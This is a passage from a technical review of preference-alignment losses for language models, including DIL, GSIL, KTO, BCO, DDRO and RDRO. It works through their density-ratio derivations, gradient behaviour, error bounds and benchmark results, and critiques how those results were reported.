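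For one pair, gradient descent on DIL's loss pushes log π_θ(y_w|x) up with weight u_w h″(u_w) and log π_θ(y_l|x) down with weight u_l² h″(u_l). The two weights are equal at the start of training, when the ratios u_w and u_l are both 1. If both ratios then fall to 0.1, the winner's weight becomes ten times the loser's, whatever the generator h. In DPO, the two weights are always equal.

This reduces the risk that the likelihood of chosen responses will fall during training but does not rule it out, because the same network models both the chosen and rejected responses, which often share many words. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with DIL, the likelihood of chosen responses still fell, but by less than with a margin loss.

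GSIL's comparison with self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) tests the idea more directly. Both methods contrast good answers with the model's own, but SPIN uses DPO's pairwise loss and GSIL gives each response its own term. When the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7b-sft was trained with each method, SPIN made the good answers less likely, while GSIL made them more likely with every loss tested. GSIL with the logistic loss also scored higher than SPIN on GSM8K (31.8% vs. 28.6%) and on the HumanEval programming test (36.6% vs. 31.7%). These gaps are about 1.8 and 0.9 standard errors, so the effect on likelihood is clearer than the effect on accuracy.

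### Results

Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with DIL and report that it outperformed existing preference methods on tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The most striking result is on GSM8K with Llama, where DIL scored 48.98% and DPO 38.67%. DIL answered 136 more of the test's 1,319 problems correctly. This lead is more than 5 standard errors, so the choice of problems can't explain it, but differences in tuning or between training runs could.

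Comparing DIL only with DPO also can't show whether DIL made the model better at mathematics or just avoided damage that DPO did. The second explanation would fit the likelihood results. In mathematics, as the GSIL paper points out, the chosen response is often the correct solution, so making it less likely is harmful. Chen and colleagues found that NCA, which keeps the chosen likelihood from falling, beat DPO on mathematics and coding. A natural control would be DPO with an added term for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

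DIL also had higher win rates than DPO on Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset) and Anthropic-HH dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge. These rates measure quality, not whether the policy has learned the chosen distribution. A policy that imitated the chosen responses perfectly would win half its comparisons with them. GSIL won about 60% on Anthropic-HH, so it did better than the responses it was meant to imitate.

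One possible reason is β, for which the GSIL experiments tried values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Apart from a constant shift that GSIL also tunes, its logistic loss is lowest when u equals the density ratio raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a density ratio of 1.3 gives u a target of almost 14. The policy then moves far beyond the chosen distribution in the direction of the better responses, much as it does in DPO when β is small. Small values of β usually worked better in the GSIL experiments.

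As for the generator, Xiao and colleagues compared LSIF, UKL and the logistic loss in DIL and found no consistent winner. The GSIL experiments tried more losses:

| GSIL loss | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning) | 40.4 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 6.25 |
| KLIEP | 56.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 | 6.84 |
| LSIF | 56.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 | 6.68 |
| Hinge | 55.1 | 30.6 | 32.3 | 6.58 |
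| Brier | 58.8 | 28.8 | 32.9 | 6.85 |
| Exponential | 57.2 | 30.5 | 34.3 | 6.71 |
| Logistic | 55.4 | 31.8 | 36.6 | 6.89 |

The logistic loss is best in three of these four columns, but the differences are small. On HumanEval, the gap between the logistic loss and LSIF is nine of 164 problems.

The hinge loss can't recover a density ratio, because its best score is 1 wherever the numerator density is larger and −1 wherever it is smaller, however large the difference. Yet it matched KLIEP and LSIF on GSM8K and was at most slightly behind on the other tests. If GSIL's gains came from accurate ratio estimates, the hinge loss should have done clearly worse. Most of the improvement seems to come from making good answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely.

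Zhao and colleagues separately test DIL on Qwen2.5-7B agents in ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. Each has one test set of familiar task types and another with unseen variations. The DPO row shows results for ETO, which applies DPO to expert and failed attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
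|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.7 | 83.6 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| DPO (ETO) | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| DIL | 73.6 | 88.8 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| UKL without turn weights | 75.0 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 63.9 |
| UKL with turn weights | 75.5 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 64.5 |

DIL scores 0.9 to 2.8 points higher than DPO in three of the four columns and 1.4 points lower in the other. The last row is Zhao and colleagues' own method, which gives more weight to steps where the reference policy was unsure. Removing those weights should leave a loss of DIL's kind, but the run without them scored up to 1.4 points higher than their DIL baseline. Two versions of nearly the same method therefore differ by about as much as DIL and DPO do in some columns. Zhao and colleagues used only the UKL generator and left a comparison of generators on agent tasks for future work.

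## Learning from unpaired good and bad labels

DIL gives each response its own term in the loss but still takes its responses from preference pairs. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is easier to collect. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed that a model can learn from such labels alone. Let u(y) = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), as before. For a good response, the KTO loss is

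1 − σ(β(log u − z)),

and for a bad response the sign inside σ changes. The reference point z is a rough estimate of how far the policy has moved from π_ref. The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky, whose theory of how people perceive gains and losses suggested the shape of the loss.

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) train a classifier instead. Their method, BCO, uses the loss −log σ(β log u − δ) for good responses and −log σ(δ − β log u) for bad ones, where δ is a running midpoint between the two groups' average scores. On pairs, this loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss.

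Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), by Higuchi and Suzuki, uses the same kind of labels but starts from a density ratio. It requires an assumption about where the responses came from, but no theory of how raters judge them.

### The mixture assumption

Suppose the reference policy writes a response and a rater labels it good with probability a(y|x). Let α be the average of a over the reference policy's responses. Then the good and bad responses have the distributions

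p+ = π_ref · a/α and p- = π_ref · (1 − a)/(1 − α),

and the reference policy is a mixture of the two:

π_ref = αp+ + (1 − α)p-.

DDRO assumes that this holds with the same α for every prompt. (Winners and losers of pairs drawn from π_ref are the case α = ½, which is why their chosen-to-reference ratio could not exceed 2.)

As an example, take three equally likely responses that raters label good 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, so that α = ½:

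| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses, p+ | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Bad responses, p- | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| p-/p+ | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| p+/π_ref | 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

Dividing the mixture formula by p+ and solving for the ratio gives p-/p+ = (π_ref/p+ − α)/(1 − α). DDRO puts the policy in place of p+, so its modelled ratio is

ρ_θ = (1/u − α)/(1 − α).

With the logistic generator, the Bregman divergence between the true and modelled ratios becomes the loss

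E_good[log(1 + ρ_θ)] + E_bad[log(1 + 1/ρ_θ)].

For α = ½ this simplifies to

−E_good[log(u/2)] − E_bad[log(1 − u/2)].

The formula for p+ implies a = α·p+/π_ref, so αu is the policy's estimate of the probability that a rater would label the response good. At α = ½, DDRO is therefore the ordinary log loss for predicting the label with this estimate.

### Consistency and cyclic preferences

DDRO is statistically consistent, meaning that π_θ approaches p+ as the data grow, if the policy can represent p+ and the mixture assumption holds. This is because the divergence is zero only when ρ_θ equals p-/p+, which happens only when π_θ equals p+, however the raters arrived at their labels.

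DPO also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, as does BPO in Kim and colleagues' formulation. Higuchi and Suzuki give an example of cyclic preferences that violate it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with the same probability t above ½. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of each comparison is the difference between two rewards, so the three log-odds around the cycle sum to zero. Since they are equal, each must be zero, so t = ½, which contradicts the assumption that t is above ½.

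DDRO still doesn't learn the cycle. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and we split every pair into one good and one bad response. Each response in the cycle wins as often as it loses, so p+ is uniform too. DPO's loss also has its minimum at the uniform policy. No probability distribution over responses can express a cycle, and DDRO avoids the contradiction because its labels don't record which response beat which.

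The same happens in the earlier example, where most raters prefer C to A but DPO makes the two equally likely. In that example, p+ is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, so DDRO also makes A and C equally likely.

### Labelled good or best?

A policy that matches p+ writes each response as often as it appears among the approved responses. In the example with 80%, 50% and 20% approval, it still writes C 13% of the time. Raters would approve 62% of its answers, compared with 50% for the reference policy and 80% for a policy that always writes A.

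p+ is also the optimal policy of the RLHF objective at β = 1 if the reward is log a. DDRO thus maximizes a reward, but one with a fixed scale and a fixed penalty, which may be milder than a developer wants.

The rival methods target a higher approval rate than that of p+. In the example, the BCO loss at β = 1 is lowest when the three responses have probabilities 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048, which gives 71% approval. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if the KTO loss weights good and bad labels equally and raters disagree about two responses, the optimal policy always produces the one the majority prefers. Neither method converges to p+, but p+ wouldn't suit someone who wants the best answer every time.

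The usefulness of p+ also depends on what the labels measure. Takahashi and colleagues use "true human preference" to mean the distribution that a given annotator defines, not a preference all humans share. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) raises this issue for UltraFeedback, whose raw scores cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The common binary version combines these scores into one label, which has to favour one side whenever helpfulness and safety conflict, and a consistent method would reproduce that choice.

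### Where DDRO's training breaks

The modelled ratio ρ_θ falls to zero when u reaches 1/α, that is, when the policy's probability is π_ref/α, and is negative beyond that point. A negative ratio implies that raters would approve the response more than 100% of the time, and it leaves the loss on a bad response, log(1 + 1/ρ_θ), undefined.

Gradients explode before the policy reaches that point. At α = ½, the loss pushes down the log-probability of a bad response with weight u/(2 − u), which is 1 at the start of training, when u = 1, rises to 19 at u = 1.9 and is infinite at u = 2. The loss on good responses doesn't help, because it pushes their log-probability up with weight 1 however large u gets.

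A long response doubles in probability, reaching u = 2, when each token becomes only a fraction of a percent more likely. A bad response that shares most of its wording with good ones can easily cross the limit when the policy makes that wording more likely. If raters always approve a response, its correct value of u is 1/α, which is exactly the limit.

Takahashi and colleagues attribute the instability to p-/p+, which diverges where good and bad responses don't overlap. Under the logistic loss, though, the gradients blow up at only one extreme, where ρ_θ is zero and its inverse diverges. At the other extreme, as u approaches zero, ρ_θ goes to infinity, but the weight on bad responses goes to zero and the weight on good ones stays finite.

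### What the log-sigmoid fix changes

To control the spikes, Higuchi and Suzuki pass each logarithm in the loss through another function, log σ. At α = ½ the losses become

- −log(1 + u/2) for a good response
- −log(2 − u/2) for a bad response.

The weight on a bad response is now u/(4 − u), which is only 1 at u = 2. (The formula in its original form still takes the logarithm of a negative number beyond that point, so an implementation has to handle this case separately.)

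Takahashi and colleagues object that this changes the objective, so the consistency guarantee no longer covers the loss DDRO actually uses. They are right, because an increasing function leaves the minimizer unchanged when applied to the whole loss, but not when applied to each sample separately.

We can work out how far the minimum moves. Setting the derivative at each response to zero gives p+/(2 + u) = p-/(4 − u), and solving this gives the policy

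2p+ − p- = π_ref + 3(p+ − π_ref).

The fixed loss therefore moves the policy three times as far from the reference as p+ is, as long as neither p+ nor p- is more than twice the other at any response. The example breaks this condition because they differ by a factor of four. The minimum there is at 0.667, 0.333 and 0, so the policy never produces C, although raters approve it a fifth of the time.

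Approval rises from 62% to 70%, but the resulting policy isn't the one the theorem guarantees, and more data won't bring it closer to p+.

DDRO's loss also includes a KL penalty, but Higuchi and Suzuki leave it out of the gradient computation for stability, so it has no effect on training.

### A ratio with an upper bound

Relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), by Takahashi and colleagues, estimates a different ratio:

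r* = p+/π_ref = p+/(αp+ + (1 − α)p-).

Statisticians call this a relative density ratio because its denominator contains the numerator distribution. It can't exceed 1/α, even where p- is zero. The policy's estimate of the ratio is u, which involves no subtraction that could give a negative value.

The logistic generator gives E_ref[log(1 + u)] + E_good[log(1 + 1/u)], which is DIL's logistic loss with true reference samples. RDRO then uses the mixture assumption to replace the average over reference samples by α times the average over good responses plus 1 − α times the average over bad ones:

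E_good[(1 + α) log(1 + u) − log u] + (1 − α) E_bad[log(1 + u)].

The derivatives with respect to the log-probability of a response are

- c+ = (αu − 1)/(1 + u) for a good response
- c- = (1 − α)u/(1 + u) for a bad one.

Gradient descent raises a good response's probability while c+ is negative, stops when u = 1/α and lowers it when u is larger. c+ is bounded between −1 and α, and c- between 0 and 1 − α. Takahashi and colleagues stress that gradient clipping can't replace these bounds, because it shrinks the batch's gradient only after a few extreme samples have determined its direction.

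The next table compares the weights at α = ½. A positive number means the loss raises a good response or lowers a bad one.

| | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | u = 1.9 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRO without the fix, good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DDRO without the fix, bad | 0.05 | 0.33 | 1 | 19 | undefined |
| DDRO with the fix, good | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| DDRO with the fix, bad | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.90 | undefined |
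| RDRO, good | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| RDRO, bad | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The first column shows another advantage of RDRO. If training has accidentally made a good response ten times less likely, RDRO applies a strong push to restore its probability, while the fixed version of DDRO applies almost none.

Takahashi and colleagues point out that the function in DDRO's fix, log σ, is a reflected form of the softplus function log(1 + exp(t)), which appears naturally in their own RDRO loss. The resemblance is superficial, because RDRO applies softplus to log u, which leaves the minimum where it was, while DDRO applies log σ to a finished loss, which moves the minimum.

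The two methods are more closely related in another way. If we rewrite DDRO's original loss in terms of u, it is also a Bregman loss for p+/π_ref, with a generator whose second derivative is

h″(u) = 1/[u(1 − αu)(1 + (1 − 2α)u)].

For RDRO, h″(u) = 1/[u(1 + u)]. DDRO and RDRO therefore estimate the same quantity with different generators, and the curvature of DDRO's generator becomes infinite at u = 1/α. On pairs, the choice of generator mostly affects how fast training goes and which errors are tolerable, but with unpaired labels it also determines whether training works.

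RDRO also has a predecessor in noise contrastive alignment (NCA). At α = ½, RDRO's loss on a pair split into a good and a bad response is identical to NCA's at β = 1. RDRO extends this loss to single labels and other values of α, and adds the analysis of consistency.

Both methods use the mixture assumption for convenience. Anyone who has the reference policy can sample from it and estimate E_ref[log(1 + u)] directly, without α or bad labels, as GSIL does with the model's own responses. Using labelled bad responses avoids this sampling, but the result then depends on whether those responses resemble the reference policy's.

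### What the error bounds tell us

Both papers bound how far a policy trained on N good and M bad responses is from p+. They measure the error by the squared difference between the two probabilities of a response, averaged over good responses. With L as the smallest divergence any policy in the model class can reach, the bounds are:

- DDRO: 2(1 − α)²/(α² m₊² μ) · [L + 4C′(R_N + R_M)]
- RDRO: 2/(αμ) · [L + 4C(αR_N + (1 − α)R_M)]

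R_N and R_M measure how easily the model class can fit random noise, and normally shrink like 1/√N and 1/√M. The constant μ is a lower bound on h″, and C and C′ measure how sharply the divergence can change.

The important difference is m₊, the smallest probability that p+ gives to any response it can produce. If a response has 200 tokens and each has probability ½, its probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so 1/m₊² is at least 10¹²⁰. A squared difference between probabilities cannot exceed 1, so DDRO's bound is uninformative until N reaches roughly 10²⁴⁰.

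RDRO's bound has no such factor, and Takahashi and colleagues call it significantly tighter. But the error it limits is tiny for long texts, whatever the policy does. If no response has a probability above 10⁻⁶⁰, the squared error is at most 10⁻¹²⁰, even for a policy that never writes a good response. A guarantee that the error is below one in a million would then hold for every such policy. This error is informative only for short answers such as "yes", which can have a high probability.

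An earlier step in the proof gives a more useful bound, which limits the average squared error in the ratio, E_ref[(u − r*)²], to 2/μ times the divergence. The sum of |π_θ − p+| over all responses is at most the square root of this average. If the average squared error is 0.01, the policy misplaces at most 5% of its probability, however long the responses are. Takahashi and colleagues then multiply by π_ref² and use only the fact that it is at most 1, which loses this guarantee.

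However, the proof has a gap in the step from the training loss to the true loss. The loss depends on the ratio π_θ/π_ref, so its bound should involve the capacity of these ratios to fit noise. The proof instead uses the capacity of the probabilities π_θ and omits the factor 1/π_ref that connects the two. For long responses, this factor is as enormous as the one in DDRO's bound.

The constants are also a problem for the logistic generator, which RDRO uses in practice. Its h″ goes to zero as the ratio grows and to infinity as the ratio approaches zero. A positive μ and a finite C exist only if the policy's ratios stay between fixed positive bounds, but training is designed to push u towards zero on bad responses.

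With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible policy and a valid mixture assumption, RDRO's loss still has its minimum at p+. However, the bounds do not establish that a realistic amount of data gets the policy close to p+.

### When some prompts are harder than others

In practice, the share of good responses varies by prompt. Jung and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes well but codes badly, so most of its thumbs-up come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from coding prompts. They found such differences in UltraFeedback. When they counted a helpfulness score of 5 as good, about half of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to conversational prompts were good, compared with a far smaller share of its answers to question-answering tasks.

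If α is the overall share and the labels come in their natural proportions, the RDRO loss pulls u towards a(y|x)/α. The correct value is a(y|x)/α(x), where α(x) is the share for that prompt. For example, suppose α = ½ and raters approve only 10% of the reference policy's answers to a hard prompt. An answer with 20% approval has twice the average approval for that prompt, so the correct u is 2, but the loss pulls u towards 0.4 and makes the answer less likely. On an easy prompt with α(x) = 0.9, the loss pulls u towards 1.2 for an answer with 60% approval, making it more likely even though its approval is below average.

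Since probabilities must add up to one, the policy can't meet such targets for all responses at once. But a dataset with one response per prompt contains nothing to correct the mistake. When the policy lowers the probability of labelled answers to hard prompts, that probability can go to answers nobody has rated.

BCO addresses a related problem, which is that good and bad responses can come from different mixes of prompts. A small classifier predicts from the prompt whether a response will be labeled good, and BCO uses the predicted odds to weight the bad responses so that their prompt mix matches that of the good ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by taking most of the good responses from one task and most of the bad ones from another. When only a quarter of the data had both kinds of response for a prompt, KTO and unweighted BCO fell below the fine-tuned starting model on the task that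 supplied most of the bad responses, while weighted BCO stayed above it.

Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest estimating α(x) with a small model. The loss would then average log(1 + u) over all labelled responses and add log(1 + 1/u) divided by α(x) for each good one. This would pull u towards a(y|x)/α(x), the correct target. They leave this extension for future work.

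### Results

Higuchi and Suzuki compared DDRO with KTO, BCO and DPO on Pythia models and LLaMA 7B. In their ICML abstract, they report that DDRO outperforms existing methods.

Takahashi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 instruction models on two datasets. UF-G has 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses, with one response per prompt. MIX-14K was made by splitting 6,750 preference pairs, so every prompt has one good and one bad response. They set α to the share of good labels, which is 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, averaged over three training runs.

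| Data and method | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-3B | Llama-3B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G, KTO | 5.2% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| UF-G, DDRO | 5.4% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| UF-G, RDRO | 5.6% | 8.9% | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| MIX-14K, KTO | 5.3% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| MIX-14K, DDRO | 5.2% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| MIX-14K, RDRO | 5.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| MIX-14K pairs, DPO | 7.1% | 12.4% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
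| MIX-14K pairs, SimPO | 6.6% | 12.6% | 9.8% | 15.9% |

On UF-G, RDRO leads with every model, and its lead over DDRO is largest with Llama-8B, at 1.7 points. Repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so a lucky training run doesn't explain the lead. But the significance tests account only for variation between runs. With 805 test prompts, a win rate of 17% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of prompts, so a different set of prompts could shrink or eliminate the lead.

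The evidence for RDRO is clearer on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks with fixed answers. With Llama-8B trained on UF-G, RDRO scored 70.1% and DDRO 61.5%. On MIX-14K the two scored about the same, with RDRO at 69.4% and DDRO at 69.9%.

KTO scored 19.0% on that benchmark after training on UF-G, compared with 66.8% after training on MIX-14K. A gap that large suggests that the UF-G run damaged the model, possibly because of its settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the labels so that the total weight on good responses is 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. On UF-G this means giving each good response 1.6 to 2.4 times the weight of a bad one, but Takahashi and colleagues report no such adjustment. In one of the original KTO experiments, halving the weight on good responses reduced the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6% to 30.5%.

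The low learning rate probably also hurt KTO's results. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶, but Takahashi and colleagues used a tenth of that for every method, following the *TRL documentation* for the Hugging Face training library they used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 13.0% to 16.6% on AlpacaEval after KTO training at the recommended rate on the full UltraFeedback data, compared with about 8% in the table. The data and other settings differ, but the large gap between KTO and RDRO on UF-G is weak evidence of how the two would compare if both were tuned.

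On MIX-14K, DPO and SimPO clearly beat all three unpaired methods with the Qwen models, but DDRO and RDRO beat DPO and SimPO with the Llama models. RDRO with α = ½ is the same as NCA at β = 1 on these data, so the results also compare DPO with NCA. One possible reason for the mixed results is that RDRO has no β, so its target is fixed at p+. DPO with a small β has a target much further from the reference policy, which may help weak models more.

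The AlpacaEval results also omit the starting models' scores, so it is unclear how much any method improved its model. In the BPO experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% before any preference training, which is higher than every score here. A different Llama version or a stronger comparison model in the benchmark could explain the difference.

Takahashi and colleagues also varied α and found that RDRO beat DDRO at every value on UF-G and performed comparably on MIX-14K. They conclude that α needs no precise tuning, but this doesn't show that the mixture assumption is harmless. At the start of training, where u = 1, RDRO's two coefficients are −(1 − α)/2 and (1 − α)/2, so α changes only the size of the gradient, which their optimizer, AdamW, mostly cancels. A wrong α would do most of its harm later, when the policy has had time to approach its target, and one pass over UF-G in batches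 of 128 is only about 123 steps.

The same applies to consistency, since a run this short can't show whether a policy converges to p+. But the training curves fit the theory in one respect. With Llama-8B on UF-G, DDRO moved the log-probabilities of both good and bad responses much further from the reference than RDRO did, as one would expect from a fix that moves the target away from the reference. DDRO's gradients were nevertheless smaller and looked more stable.

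UF-G also violates the mixture assumption in another way. Takahashi and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo as the labeller, but it may have written the answers, as it did in Jung and colleagues' procedure. The dataset's full name in Hugging Face's example for BCO includes "gpt-3.5-turbo-helpfulness", which matches that procedure. If GPT-3.5-turbo did write the answers, neither the good nor the bad responses came from the Qwen or Llama model in training, and the share of 0.39 describes GPT-3.5-turbo's answers.

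The loss then pulls the policy towards π_ref · a/α instead of p+. Among the answers the model already tends to write, this target favours those that raters would approve, and it doesn't copy GPT-3.5-turbo's style. That makes it a better target than p+ for a model that writes better than GPT-3.5-turbo.
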